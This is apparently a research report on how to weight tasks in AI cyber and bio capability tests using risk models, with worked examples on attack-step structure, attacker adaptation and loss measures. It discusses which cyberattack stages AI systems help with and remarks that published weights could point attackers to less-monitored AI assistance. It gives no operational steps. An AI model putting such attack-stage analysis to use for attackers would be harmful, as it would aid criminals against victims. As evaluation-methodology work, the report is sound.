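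Analysts could average the models, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. Jackson and colleagues describe a version called Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that are likely to predict well. Weather forecasters can learn which models predict well by checking them against each day's weather. Analysts of catastrophic AI risk have no comparable record, so they would have to weight the models by judgement. Agreement between models is also less reassuring if they all rely on the same experts or leave out the same defences.

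Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the ranking of Shapley values stays the same when different people provide the estimates. SaferAI's scenario of ransomware against smaller firms allows a rough version of this check, with mixed results. In its analysis of the human experts' estimates, October 2025 AI raises the chance of success mainly through privilege escalation and only a little through lateral movement. In the conversion based on the simulated experts' best guesses, execution contributes much more than any other step, and privilege escalation and lateral movement contribute almost equally. The two calculations also summarise the experts' ranges differently, which may explain some of the difference.

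Even a perfectly stable ranking would show only that the model is coherent. Suppose ten experts assess the three-step attack, and their estimates differ, but all of them think AI has made success at B two to four times as likely and success at A at most 1.3 times as likely. B then ranks first every time. Now suppose attackers must also avoid detection, a step the analyst left out, and AI has made success at that step five times as likely. With the original improvements of 1.2 for A and 3 for B, avoiding detection should get 56% of the weight, B 38% and A 6%. Asking another hundred experts about A, B and C would not reveal the omission. The ranking could also be stable because the experts share a false belief, or because one AI system is simulating all of them.

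The accuracy a model needs depends on its use. Jackson and colleagues think a rough indication of direction may be enough for choosing between safeguards, while setting a risk threshold may require cautious assumptions and upper estimates of the harm. Many current models cover so few scenarios that their results are closer to lower estimates. By this standard, weights that only guide the choice of new tests need less support than weights that determine whether a system crosses a threshold.

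### When to stop using numbers

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss how to sort AI systems into risk levels. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends numerical estimates of likelihood and severity wherever feasible. If the error bars are unacceptably large, companies should systematically describe a representative set of harmful scenarios and assess them in words. The highest level would then mean that a scenario could happen in full, and lower levels would mean that parts of it could. The paper recommends levels based on capabilities alone only as a last resort, for risks where even scenarios do not work.

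Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity well suited to numerical risk estimates. The field has established methods and some data on risk without AI, and companies already report many incidents. Minor AI-assisted attacks will also probably come before major ones, which gives analysts a chance to correct their models. The severity of a loss of control is much harder to estimate because the possible outcomes vary widely. Whole-attack tests are likewise practical for many cyberattacks but can't reproduce a global loss of control. They are therefore least available where risk estimates are weakest, and testers there may have to rely on written scenarios and tests of separate abilities.

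The convening did not settle how large an error bar is unacceptable. For test weights, one reasonable standard is whether the uncertainty changes the decision. If one system scores higher than another under every plausible set of weights, the tester can report that result even if the weights are very uncertain. If the ranking depends on which expert supplied the estimates, a single weighted score would hide the disagreement, and it would be better to publish the results for each task with a written account of the scenarios.

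## How alternative routes and linked capabilities change the weights

The weights depend on how the steps combine as well as on the step probabilities, so better probability estimates alone would not determine the weights. In the three-step attack, AI raises the chance of completing step A from 0.5 to 0.6 and step B from 0.1 to 0.3, and leaves step C at 0.8. If attackers need all three steps and the steps succeed or fail independently, B gets 86% of the log-scale weight. With the same probabilities but a different structure, B's weight can be anything from 0% to 100%.

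### A second way past a step

Suppose attackers who fail at B can try another method, which works 25% of the time and which AI does not improve. They now get past this stage unless both methods fail:

chance of passing the stage = 1 − (1 − chance of B) × (1 − chance of the alternative)

The stage's chance of success is 1 − 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.325 at baseline and 1 − 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.475 with AI. AI now multiplies that chance by 1.46 instead of 3. B's share is ln 1.46 ÷ (ln 1.46 + ln 1.2), or 68%. A's share rises from 14% to 32%, although nothing about A has changed.

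If the alternative works 60% of the time, the chance of passing the stage rises only from 0.64 to 0.72, a factor of 1.125. B's share falls to 39%, and A ranks first. The order switches where the alternative works about 47% of the time, because the stage and A then improve by the same factor.

B matters less in these cases because attackers no longer depend on it, not because the attack is less dangerous. With the 60% alternative, the expected loss without AI is already $25.6 billion a year, compared with $4 billion in the original example.

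The formula assumes that attackers can try both methods, and that their chances with one don't depend on whether they fail at the other. In SaferAI's cyber study, Murray and colleagues use this rule for some techniques within an attack step, but use a separate rule, called CHOICE, when attackers can attempt only one. If attackers choose the better method and the alternative works 25% of the time, AI raises their chance of success at this stage from 25% to 30%. This is a factor of 1.2, the same as for A, so A and B get 50% each. If the alternative works 60% of the time, nobody uses B even after AI has tripled its chance of success, so B's weight is zero. The weights are the same if attackers can try both methods but one skill decides both, so that anyone who fails at the easier method would also fail at the harder one.

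AI could also improve the alternative. If it raises the alternative from 25% to 50%, and B from 10% to 30% as before, the chance of passing the stage doubles from 0.325 to 0.65. Each improvement has a smaller effect once the other has happened. B's multiplies the chance by 1.46 if it comes first and by 1.18 if it comes second, so the order matters even on the log scale. Averaging over the orders gives weights of 21% for A, 31% for B and 48% for the alternative. A safeguard on one method also does less while AI still helps with the other. Removing AI's help with B alone would cut the expected loss by $4.8 billion a year, and removing its help with the alternative alone would cut it by $8.4 billion. Removing both would cut it by $15.6 billion, more than the two separate cuts added together.

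Real attackers often have such alternatives. Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for getting into a network, which attackers can do by deceiving an employee or exploiting a software flaw. They also think attackers could complete two of the six stages of a biological attack in more than one way. An analyst who gives such a stage a single low probability will underestimate the chance of success.

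This matters for the biological threshold that Anterola and colleagues hope will eventually be possible. It would apply if AI raised the chance of success by more than a preset factor, such as two, and if the gains came from three stages where the obstacles are mainly physical or require hands-on skill. The other stages would effectively have zero weight. But two of the three stages that count are the ones with alternative routes. If AI doubled the chance of success on one route from 5% to 10%, while two other routes stayed at 20% each, attackers would be only 8% more likely to get past the stage. Anterola and colleagues leave open whether the alternatives are good enough to matter, and suspect this depends on how skilled the attackers are.

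SaferAI's models contain only one path through each attack. Murray and colleagues decided against full attack trees because data on particular kinds of network are sparse and experts might not be able to supply so many estimates. As a result, a change of route can look like an increase in attackers. In the scenario of ransomware against smaller firms, the analysts started with about 32 suitable groups and kept the 29% that get in by one particular route. If AI made that route more attractive, groups might switch to it from other routes. The number of groups in the model could then more than triple without any new criminals, and a tester would give weight to AI attracting new attackers when it had only redirected existing ones.

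Whole pathways can be linked too. Anterola and colleagues give the example of stolen login details, which can lead to ransomware. An analyst who adds the losses from login theft to those from ransomware may count some losses twice, and so give too much weight to the skills used in the theft. Anterola and colleagues recommend a tree in which each loss belongs to one final outcome.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

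Attackers who are good at one step are often good at the others. In the extreme case, one skill decides all three steps. If the top 50% of attackers by skill can do A at baseline, the top 10% can do B and the top 80% can do C, then everyone who can do B can also do A and C. The attack therefore succeeds 10% of the time, the same rate as its hardest step, instead of the 4% it would if the steps were independent.

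With AI, the top 60% can do A, the top 30% can do B and the top 80% can still do C, so the attack succeeds 30% of the time. The improvement in A makes no difference because the people who have just become able to do A still can't do B, so B gets 100% of the weight.

Weaker correlation has a similar effect. If success is perfectly correlated in half of all attempts and independent in the other half, the chance of success rises from 7% to 22.2%. The improvement in A accounts for a factor of only 1.057, so A's share is ln 1.057 ÷ ln 3.17, or 5%.

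The table collects the results. C gets no weight in any row.

| Structure | Success at baseline | Success with AI | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps required and independent | 4% | 14.4% | 14% | 86% |
| Alternative to B works 25% of the time | 13% | 22.8% | 32% | 68% |
| Alternative to B works 60% of the time | 25.6% | 34.6% | 61% | 39% |
| 25% alternative, attackers use only the better method | 10% | 14.4% | 50% | 50% |
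| 60% alternative, attackers use only the better method | 24% | 28.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Steps perfectly correlated in half of attempts | 7% | 22.2% | 5% | 95% |
| Steps perfectly correlated | 10% | 30% | 0% | 100% |

The probabilities in the original example, like SaferAI's, are conditional on success at the earlier steps, so multiplying them gives the right total. In the correlated rows, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8 are instead the chances that a randomly chosen attacker could do each step if tested on it alone. Multiplying these gives 4%, but the right total under perfect correlation is 10%.

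Multiplying the step probabilities gives an exact result only if the estimators supply conditional probabilities. Anterola and colleagues define the step probabilities in their cyber model as conditional, but say they neglect correlation between stages. For biological attacks, they want a separate set of estimates for each level of attacker, since a team that has managed one difficult laboratory stage is more likely to manage the next. They do not know whether experts' estimates would fully capture this correlation.

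Correct conditional probabilities can still give different weights, depending on which step the analyst starts with. With perfect correlation, the chance of completing B after completing A is 10% ÷ 50% = 20% at baseline and 30% ÷ 60% = 50% with AI, and anyone who has done both is certain to complete C. The log-scale shares are then 17% for A and 83% for B. If the analyst starts with B instead, its chance rises from 10% to 30%, and anyone who can do B is certain to complete A and C, so B gets 100%. Both calculations describe the same attackers and give the same total risk. Murray and colleagues note that the factors in such a product need not follow the order of the attack, so two careful analysts could easily choose different orders.

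The underlying problem is that a conditional probability depends on who reaches a step as well as how hard the step is. In the earlier example, half the groups are skilled, with a 90% chance at each of two steps, and half are unskilled, with a 10% chance at each. A group that has completed the first step has an 82% chance at the second, because most groups that get that far are skilled. If AI raises the unskilled groups' chance at the first step to 90% and changes nothing else, many more of them reach the second step, and the chance that a group reaching it will complete it falls to 50%. On the log scale, the first step gets a share of 54% and the second gets −46%, although AI has not made the second step any harder.

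A tester who took the −46% literally would treat skill at the second step as a safety feature. Modelling the two kinds of group separately avoids this mistake. AI has changed only the unskilled groups' chance of succeeding at the first step, so that step gets all the weight.

### One improvement that raises every step

Like attackers' abilities, AI abilities can be correlated. Jackson and colleagues observe that a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. They say that most current risk models assume independent parameters, which is "rarely justified", but that correcting this takes a lot of work. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairwise correlations, so a model with five parameters has 10, and one with ten, such as SaferAI's ransomware model, has 45. The correlations would also be uncertain, and they warn that this could defeat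 the purpose of adding them. They see this as a strong reason to keep models small.

If one general improvement makes AI better at every step, separate weights may not mean anything. Suppose AI has become better at A and B only because it has become better at reasoning. The formula still gives A 14% and B 86%, but reasoning is the only cause, so its share is 100%. The 86% describes how the risk would change if AI improved at B separately from A, and a system with only that improvement may never have existed. Records of real attacks would not help much, because if every system that is better at A is also better at B, the records can't show which ability made the difference.

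The weights also matter less in this situation. A system that scores higher than another on every group of tasks will have a higher total under any positive weights. The weights become important when a system is much better at some groups of tasks than others, for example because its developer specialised it or added a safeguard that blocks help with B but not with A. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis in which Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at developing exploits, but had a less clear advantage at finding flaws.

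A tester can look for such differences in the scores of past systems. If scores on two groups of tasks have always risen together, testing only one group would save money and change few rankings. But the weights matter most for the first system that breaks the pattern, and the tester would miss it without running at least some tasks from both groups.

### Two answers about where AI matters in a cyberattack

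Anterola and colleagues point out that two of their main sources emphasise different steps. They report that SaferAI found the largest uplift at initial access and execution, whereas Folkerts and colleagues' 2026 study of the cyber range The Last Ones identified lateral movement and exfiltration (getting data out of the network) as the bottlenecks. A tester would therefore concentrate on how attackers get in and start running their software if they followed SaferAI, but on what attackers do afterwards if they followed the 2026 study.

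SaferAI estimated how much better attackers do with AI than without it, while the range shows where an AI system working alone gets stuck. AI can't add much to a step it is still bad at, so the same step can have low uplift and be a bottleneck. Suppose AI raises the chance of getting into a network from 30% to 90% but leaves the chance of spreading through it at 40%. Getting in accounts for all the added risk so far, but making that step certain would raise the risk by only 11% more, while making the spread certain would raise it by 150%. Weights should therefore follow uplift if they are meant to measure what AI has already contributed, and the bottleneck if they are meant to give early warning.

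The two studies' results also differ because of how the studies were designed. The Last Ones starts inside the network, so it can't show how well AI breaks in. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, exfiltration has a baseline probability of 85%, the level at which Murray and colleagues stopped asking experts about AI's effect on a step, so exfiltration could not have ranked high whatever the experts believed. The attacks also have different goals, since The Last Ones ends with control of a corporate network rather than a ransom demand. SaferAI's results section, unlike its summary, also lists lateral movement as influential, so the studies conflict less than they first appear to.

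The choice still has a large effect on the weights. If future AI systems raised lateral movement and exfiltration from the bottom to the top of the ranges that Anterola and colleagues tried, the chance of completing the whole attack would be 2.2 times as high. By SaferAI's estimates, the effect of October 2025 AI on initial access and execution multiplies that chance by only 1.3. If both changes happened, lateral movement and exfiltration would get 72% of the log-scale weight among the four steps.

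More recent evidence partly supports the range study. Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, tested six AI models in two simulated attacks on networks like those of large companies. The bottlenecks were mostly in obtaining login credentials and in lateral movement. As on The Last Ones, the models started with a foothold inside the network and no defender tried to stop them.

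The result depends on an unusual measure of difficulty, though. For each subtask, Lohrasbi and colleagues compared the computing, attempts and time that each model used with the average across models, and counted only use above the average. A subtask that was equally hard for every model would score zero. In the second attack, no model reached the last three of the ten subtasks, so those have no score. The measure helps developers see where some models are less efficient than others, but it can miss a subtask that stops every model.

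Lohrasbi and colleagues also had five AI judges read complete records of the strongest runs and name the main weakness. When the models had to plan the first attack themselves, poor planning was the most common diagnosis for three of the four main models, tied in one case with a fault in the testing system. When a human expert divided the same attack into subtasks, the judges mostly cited faulty commands and tool use. The judges often disagreed, but the change is plausible because the expert had already done much of the planning. Planning affects every step, so a tester who weights only individual steps may divide one weakness among several of them.

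A fairer comparison would test the same AI systems on both gaining a first foothold and spreading through the internal network. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) makes this possible by separating the two stages. Measuring uplift would also require results for human attackers with and without AI at each stage.

### Why the steps and the whole attack give different answers

Anterola and colleagues found a second mismatch that bears on how the steps combine. Multiplying their step probabilities gives an 8.4% chance of completing the attack, but Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 60% of its attempts. They describe both figures as estimates of the same quantity and leave the sevenfold gap as an open question.

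Two adjustments account for much of the gap. The step probabilities come from SaferAI's baseline, so they describe attackers without useful AI. Replacing them with the simulated experts' best guesses for AI that can solve every benchmark task, where such guesses exist, raises the product to about 17%. Also leaving out initial access, which the range provides, raises it to about 22%. This reduces the gap from a factor of seven to 2.7.

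The range's lack of defenders probably explains some of the remaining gap, and correlation between the steps could also contribute. If the experts had in effect estimated each step on its own, and success at the steps were perfectly correlated, the attack would succeed as often as its hardest step, which is execution at 60%. This matches the measured rate exactly. The match is a coincidence, but it shows that correlation could explain the rest of the gap. In that case execution would get all the weight, compared with 11% in the earlier conversion for the same level of AI.

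### How nuclear regulators treat an uncertain structure

Nuclear engineers have a formal procedure for dealing with the same problem. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and reactor operators on probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). It separates uncertainty about the numbers in a model from uncertainty about what the model leaves out, and reserves the term "model uncertainty" for cases where analysts could represent something in several ways and none is clearly more correct.

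One of their examples is not knowing whether a system needs one pump or two. In the earlier reactor example, either pump could supply enough water, and the valve caused about ten elevenths of the failures. If the reactor needs both pumps, a pump failure stops the flow about twice in 100 demands, and the valve causes only about 5% of the failures. An inspector would then have to put the pumps ahead of the valve, even though every component is as reliable as before.

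Drouin and colleagues point out that importance measures can help explore uncertainty about the probabilities in a way that is not possible for uncertainty about the logic. This is a serious limitation for test weights. Birnbaum importance, risk achievement worth and the other measures are all calculated with the gates fixed, so to see how different logic would change the weights, the analyst has to build the alternative model and recalculate them.

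Nobody could do this for every assumption in a large model. Drouin and colleagues therefore ask analysts to list the uncertain assumptions, keep those relevant to the decision, and check whether any credible alternative could change that decision. Analysts can also put several structures into one model and give each a probability, but Drouin and colleagues say this is not typical. Notable exceptions are a major reactor risk study from 1990 and a method for assessing earthquake hazards. Averaging across structures can hide their disagreement. If B's weight is 86% under one structure and 39% under another, the average is 62.5%, which is wrong under both.

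Regulators can sometimes avoid the question by accepting a consensus model, which Drouin and colleagues define as one that has a public basis, has passed peer review, and has been widely adopted by the relevant parties. AI risk has no such model. MITRE ATT&CK provides a widely used list of attack steps, but an analyst still has to decide which steps an attack requires and which can replace each other.

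The nuclear guidance also covers correlation between an analyst's errors, which is easy to overlook. Engineers often estimate the failure rates of several similar pumps from the same data. If the data are misleading, all the estimates are wrong in the same direction, even if the pumps fail independently. Drouin and colleagues call this the state-of-knowledge correlation and distinguish it from common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components.

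Experts who estimate AI's effect on several steps are in a similar position, because one belief about how useful AI is to criminals may influence all their answers. Suppose the chance of completing each of two steps is 10% without AI, and equally likely to be 10% or 50% with it, for an average of 30%. Multiplying the averages gives a 9% chance of completing both steps with AI. But if the same unknown fact determines the chance for each step, the chance of completing both is either 1% or 25%, which averages 13%, about 44% higher than 9%.

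The effect on the weights is much smaller. If the attack also has a third step that AI is known to have raised from 10% to 30%, the two uncertain steps together get 67% of the weight when the analyst ignores the link and 70% when they include it. SaferAI uses one expert's estimates in each simulation run, which captures part of this correlation in the total risk but not in the weights, because Murray and colleagues calculate the weights from the separate average of each factor.

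The regulators' question about credible alternatives makes it easier to decide whether to write more tasks for A or for B in the three-step attack. The tester does not need to know the exact structure, and correlation between the steps only strengthens the case for B. The decision would change if attackers had another way past B that AI does not improve and that works more than 47% of the time, or more than 25% of the time if they can use only one method. People who investigate real attacks may be able to judge whether such an alternative exists more reliably than they can estimate how much AI has improved B.

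## How adaptation, scenario choice and the measure of loss change the weights

A second way past step B matters only if attackers use it, but the models described so far mostly hold behaviour fixed. In these models, AI may change the number of attacks or their success rate, but attackers do not switch plans when a defence improves, and defenders do not strengthen a defence when attacks increase. The resulting weights can be accurate at first but become wrong once attackers or defenders react.

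### An event tree in which terrorists choose at random

In a 2006 risk assessment, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ranked 28 biological agents by how many deaths to expect from terrorists using them. DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method, and the review committee published its findings in 2008 as *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. Because DHS had taken its method from nuclear safety, much of the argument was about whether tools built to analyze equipment failures, such as a pump breaking down, can also describe people with goals.

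The National Research Council chapter *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* describes the model as an event tree with 17 stages. Twelve were decisions by the terrorists, such as which agent to use and what kind of target to attack, and five were chances for the authorities to detect or stop them. The model treated all 17 as random events with probabilities estimated by experts. For each agent, the software drew 500 sets of probabilities and combined them with estimates of the resulting deaths.

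DHS then divided each agent's expected deaths by the total for all 28. Like task weights, the results added up to 1 and didn't show how large the total was. The committee complained that people who manage risks need some sense of the magnitude. DHS (2008) answered, in a technical review of the committee's draft, that the officials who used the assessment wanted relative risks. Relative risks are enough to decide which agent to study first, but not how much to spend.

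The committee objected mainly to the 12 stages that represented terrorists' decisions. Terrorists watch what defenders do and look for weaknesses, so the probability that they choose a particular plan "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Suppose terrorists are equally likely to use either of two agents, each of which would kill 10,000 people, and the government buys a vaccine that cuts deaths from the first agent to 1,000. With fixed probabilities, expected deaths per attack fall from 10,000 to 5,500. If the terrorists learn about the vaccine and switch to the second agent, expected deaths stay at 10,000.

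The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* offered three replacements. The simplest keeps the tree but assumes that terrorists, wherever they have a choice, take the option with the highest expected damage. Only events outside their control remain random.

Another approach is a three-stage optimisation. The government chooses its defences, the attackers see them and choose the most damaging attack their resources allow, and the government then limits the damage with what it has already bought. The best defences are those that minimise the damage from the worst remaining attack.

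The last is a game-theory model in which the damage from each attack is uncertain. The committee admitted it did not yet know how long this model would take to run on a realistic problem. It also recommended exercises in which people play the terrorists, as a cheap way to find out what planners have overlooked. It thought that any one approach might not be enough, but that a combination would work. The committee said that until DHS had corrected the faults in its own model, nobody should base decisions on it.

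Weights change abruptly in any model where attackers always choose the most damaging plan. Suppose attackers can already carry out a plan with 1,000 expected deaths, and another plan has 600. AI that raises the second plan's expected deaths to 900 adds none to the total, because attackers still prefer the first plan. If AI raises them to 1,100, attackers switch plans and the total rises by 100. A skill needed only for the second plan would therefore have no weight until shortly before it became important.

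DHS thought such attackers were unrealistically well informed, since even the US government, after years of computer modeling, could not always predict which early choices would lead to the most deaths. The model would have to use the damage that terrorists expect to cause, and DHS had no data on that. DHS also said that its intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims when they estimated the probabilities, and that risk analysts disagreed about whether event trees suit terrorism.

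An analyst who understands terrorists well can make a good estimate of what they will do under present conditions and record it as a fixed probability. But weights are supposed to show what happens when conditions change, for example when a new AI capability or vaccine appears, and the analyst would have to estimate the probabilities again for each change.

### What attackers know that analysts do not

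DHS and others have often calculated terrorism risk as an expected loss, threat × vulnerability × consequence, where the factors are the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the loss if it does. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argues that the product leaves out correlations between the three factors, that risks calculated this way cannot simply be summed, and that ranking targets by the product does not show how best to divide a defence budget. Cox also considers the numbers subjective and ambiguous.

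An example with two targets shows the problem with correlations. An attack on the first target succeeds 80% of the time and causes $10 million in damage when it does. An attack on the second succeeds 20% of the time and causes $100 million. Multiplying the average success rate by the average damage gives an expected loss of $27.5 million per attack. Attackers who choose at random cause an average of $14 million. Those who want to do the most damage choose the second target and cause an average of $20 million, and those who mainly want to succeed choose the first and cause an average of $8 million. The formula uses the same averages for all three kinds of attacker and overestimates the damage from each.

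Calculating each target separately corrects the arithmetic, but the analyst must still work out which target attackers will choose. Cox prefers models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence. The National Research Council's later *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) recommended treating risk as some function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, while recognising how complex each is for terrorism.

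Gerald Brown, a member of the 2008 committee, took the argument further with Cox in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They imagine experts who rank five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who has seen the list avoids the top two because the defenders will be ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they will probably fail, and chooses the third. Any ranking will therefore be wrong, whereas even a random one would be right if the attacker always chose the attack ranked first. Published test weights could have similar effects if attackers used them to find the kinds of AI assistance that developers monitor least closely.

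Attackers also do their own research, so secrecy would not solve the whole problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. The easier plan has a 60% chance of success and the harder one 30%, and either would kill a million people if it worked. The table shows what happens if the attacker can find out in advance whether a plan will work. Each plan's share is its percentage of the expected deaths.

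| What the attacker can find out | What the attacker does | Expected deaths | Easier plan's share | Harder plan's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | Always tries the easier plan | 600,000 | 100% | 0% |
| Whether the easier plan will work | Tries it if it will, otherwise tries the harder one | 720,000 | 83% | 17% |
| Whether each plan will work | Tries the harder plan if it will work, otherwise the easier one if that will | 720,000 | 58% | 42% |

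Brown and Cox show that it can be a mistake to protect only against the easier plan, as an analyst who assumed the first row would. Suppose the defender can cut deaths from one plan by 90% or from both by 80%. If the attacker can research the easier plan, defending against that plan alone saves 540,000 expected lives, while defending against both saves 576,000.

The harder plan's weight ranges from 0% to 42%, although neither plan's chance of success changes. Research also raises the attacker's overall chance of success from 60% to 72%. AI that helped attackers find out which plans would work could therefore add a lot of risk without making any plan easier. A model that included only improvements in individual steps would give that ability no weight. Brown and Cox call the last row the safest for the defender because the attacker sometimes gives up, but by expected deaths it is no safer than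 the second row and worse than the first.

Attackers may also know things about themselves that the records do not show. In Brown and Cox's invented records, defenders see only the bottom row.

| Attackers | Successes with the first method | Successes with the second method |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

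Both kinds of attacker succeed about twice as often with the second method as with the first. The first looks four times as dangerous in the bottom row only because elite attackers nearly always use it. If defenders made the first method harder and attackers switched to the second, each group's success rate would roughly double. A tester who based weights on the bottom row would concentrate on the wrong method.

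In a reply to critics, Brown and Cox say that asking analysts to take terrorists' knowledge into account "may be worse than useless" when terrorists know things the analysts do not. This directly challenges DHS's defence of its estimates, but the examples show only that such mistakes are possible, not how common they are. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what attackers might learn, and recommend listing the plausible possibilities and choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. A tester can do something similar by calculating the weights for each possibility. In the example of the two plans, the easier plan ranks first in every row, so it should get more tasks, but the harder plan should get some too.

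Defenders adapt as well. Suppose they respond to AI's help with step B of the three-step attack by strengthening that step, which cuts the chance of completing it from 0.3 to 0.12, just above the baseline of 0.1. AI has then multiplied the chances of completing A and B by 1.2 each, so B's weight falls from 86% to 50%, and A gets the other 50%. The expected loss falls from $14.4 billion to $5.76 billion a year.

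However, if the defence costs $2 billion a year, that spending also counts towards the cost added by AI's help with B. A then accounts for $0.88 billion of the added cost and B for $2.88 billion, so B gets 77% of the weight. If defenders acted because the tests showed AI improving at B, cutting B's weight could also remove the warning they need next time.

### Which attackers the model includes

Who is in the model can matter as much as how they behave. Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks by starting with a published estimate that cybercrime would cost the world about $500 billion a year without AI. The 90% confidence interval for that figure is $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack by five tiers of attacker, from unskilled criminals to states, and calculate for each kind:

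added harm = baseline attempts × fractional increase in attempts × chance that an added attempt succeeds × loss per success

The phishing estimate of $19.2 billion, for example, assumes 80 million attempts a year, a 20% increase, a 12% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per successful attempt. The total for all ten is $67.9 billion a year if the public can use AI as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

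The last three columns show each group's share of the added harm under different assumptions.

| Attackers | Baseline harm | Harm added by AI | No AI defence | AI defence offsets 75% of low-skill harm | Only vetted customers have access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill, high-volume (tiers 1 and 2) | $260 billion | $49.65 billion | 73% | 40% | 45% |
| Skilled criminals who attack large organisations (tier 3) | $150 billion | $18 billion | 27% | 59% | 51% |
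| Most capable groups and states (tiers 4 and 5) | $90 billion | $0.25 billion | 0.4% | 1% | 4% |

A tester who followed the fourth column would give almost three quarters of the weight to tasks such as writing deceptive messages and simple malicious software. Only the tier 3 estimate depends on how often AI completes the cyber range The Last Ones, so the estimated harm would still be $49.9 billion if AI never completed it. The range measures the ability behind about a quarter of the harm in the model.

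The 73% is much less reliable than it looks, because Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that they would add up to $500 billion. They call the low-skill attackers' dominance "a modelling choice rather than an independent finding". Moving $100 billion of the baseline from the low-skill tiers to tier 3, with the rest of the model unchanged, would give the low-skill tiers about half of the added harm and tier 3 the other half. Uncertainty about the $500 billion total matters less for the weights, because changing it scales every group's harm equally.

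The $67.9 billion total also leaves out any help AI gives defenders. Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most advanced against the common, low-skill attacks, so they recalculate the total with part of the harm from those attacks removed. If defences offset 25% of the low-skill harm, the total falls to $55.5 billion and the low-skill share to 67%. At 50% they fall to $43.1 billion and 58%, and at 75% to $30.7 billion and 40%. More skilled attackers account for most of the remaining harm once the offset passes 63%.

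A tester would then have good reason to move weight from phishing to breaking into large networks, even though AI had become no better at either. But the researchers judged, rather than measured, that defences work best against low-skill attacks. If AI defences instead removed 75% of the harm from every group, the total would be about $17 billion and the shares would not change.

Who can use the AI also affects the weights. Anterola and colleagues assume that unskilled criminals would rarely pass a developer's identity checks, while states could pose as legitimate customers. If only vetted customers could use the AI, the estimated harm would be about $0.32 billion, and tier 3 would account for the largest share. They cite no evidence for the exact figures, but the direction is plausible. The tests for an AI system could therefore need different weights before and after its public release.

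Some gaps in the model hardly affect the weights. For example, it counts only the attacks that AI adds and assumes that AI does not help attackers who would have been active anyway. If AI also raised the success rates of existing attackers in the first three tiers to the levels the model assumes for new attacks, the total would more than double, to about $164 billion. The weights would barely change, with the low-skill share at 71%, because the omission affects the main groups to a similar degree.

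Leaving out a whole pathway is more serious, because a capability that matters only on that pathway adds nothing to the modelled loss and gets no weight. A capability that also matters on other pathways gets some weight, but too little. The remaining weights still add up to 100%, so you can't tell from the result that a pathway is missing. If Anterola and colleagues had left out low-skill attackers, tier 3 would have 99% of the weight.

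The DHS model covered 28 known agents and assumed that each attack would use only one, so an engineered agent or a combination could not affect the ranking. The National Research Council suggested a quick screening method for newly recognised threats. Models of AI risk will have gaps too, because current methods cannot handle all the variables and their interactions, according to Jackson and colleagues.

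A tester can at least calculate how large a missing pathway would have to be to change the ranking. In the original three-step attack, AI's help with B adds about $8.9 billion a year and its help with A about $1.5 billion. Suppose the missing pathway depends on a single new step. That step would outrank A if the pathway added more than $1.5 billion a year, but it would outrank B only if the pathway added more than $8.9 billion, so B's first place is much more secure than A's second place.

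### What counts as a loss

Anterola and colleagues compare their $67.9 billion figure with the damage threshold in SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. The law treats a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because their figure is an annual total and most of it comes from crimes that each cause far less than $1 billion in damage.

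A tester who counted only incidents that cost more than $1 billion would give most of the weight to the two kinds of attack in tier 5, the only ones with an average loss that high. Together they account for about $10 million of the $67.9 billion annual total, or 0.01%. Some attacks in tier 4 might also qualify, since one kind costs $500 million on average and individual cases could cost far more.

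An invented example with two pathways shows how the weights can reverse. In the first pathway, AI adds 1,000 separate attacks a year on small hospitals. Each costs $2 million, and one in 20 leads to a death. In the second, AI raises the annual chance of a major act of sabotage from 1% to 2%. The sabotage would cost $40 billion and kill 2,000 people.

| Measure of loss | Added by hospital attacks | Added by sabotage | Weight of hospital attacks | Weight of sabotage |
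|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic damage per year | $2 billion | $400 million | 83% | 17% |
| Deaths per year | 50 | 20 | 71% | 29% |
| Annual chance of an incident above California's limits | 0 | 1 percentage point | 0% | 100% |

The hospital attacks cause five times as much expected damage as the sabotage and more than twice as many expected deaths, but none of them comes close to either limit. An AI system that helps only with the hospital attacks is therefore more dangerous than one that helps only with the sabotage when measured by expected annual damage or deaths, but less dangerous when measured by the chance of catastrophe. Better probability estimates could not settle which system should score higher.

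The last row depends on what counts as one incident. If a single piece of malicious software hit all 1,000 hospitals in the same week, it would cause $2 billion of damage, and a court might well treat the attacks as one event. They would then pass the $1 billion limit, and tasks that measure AI's help with them would need weight under all three measures.

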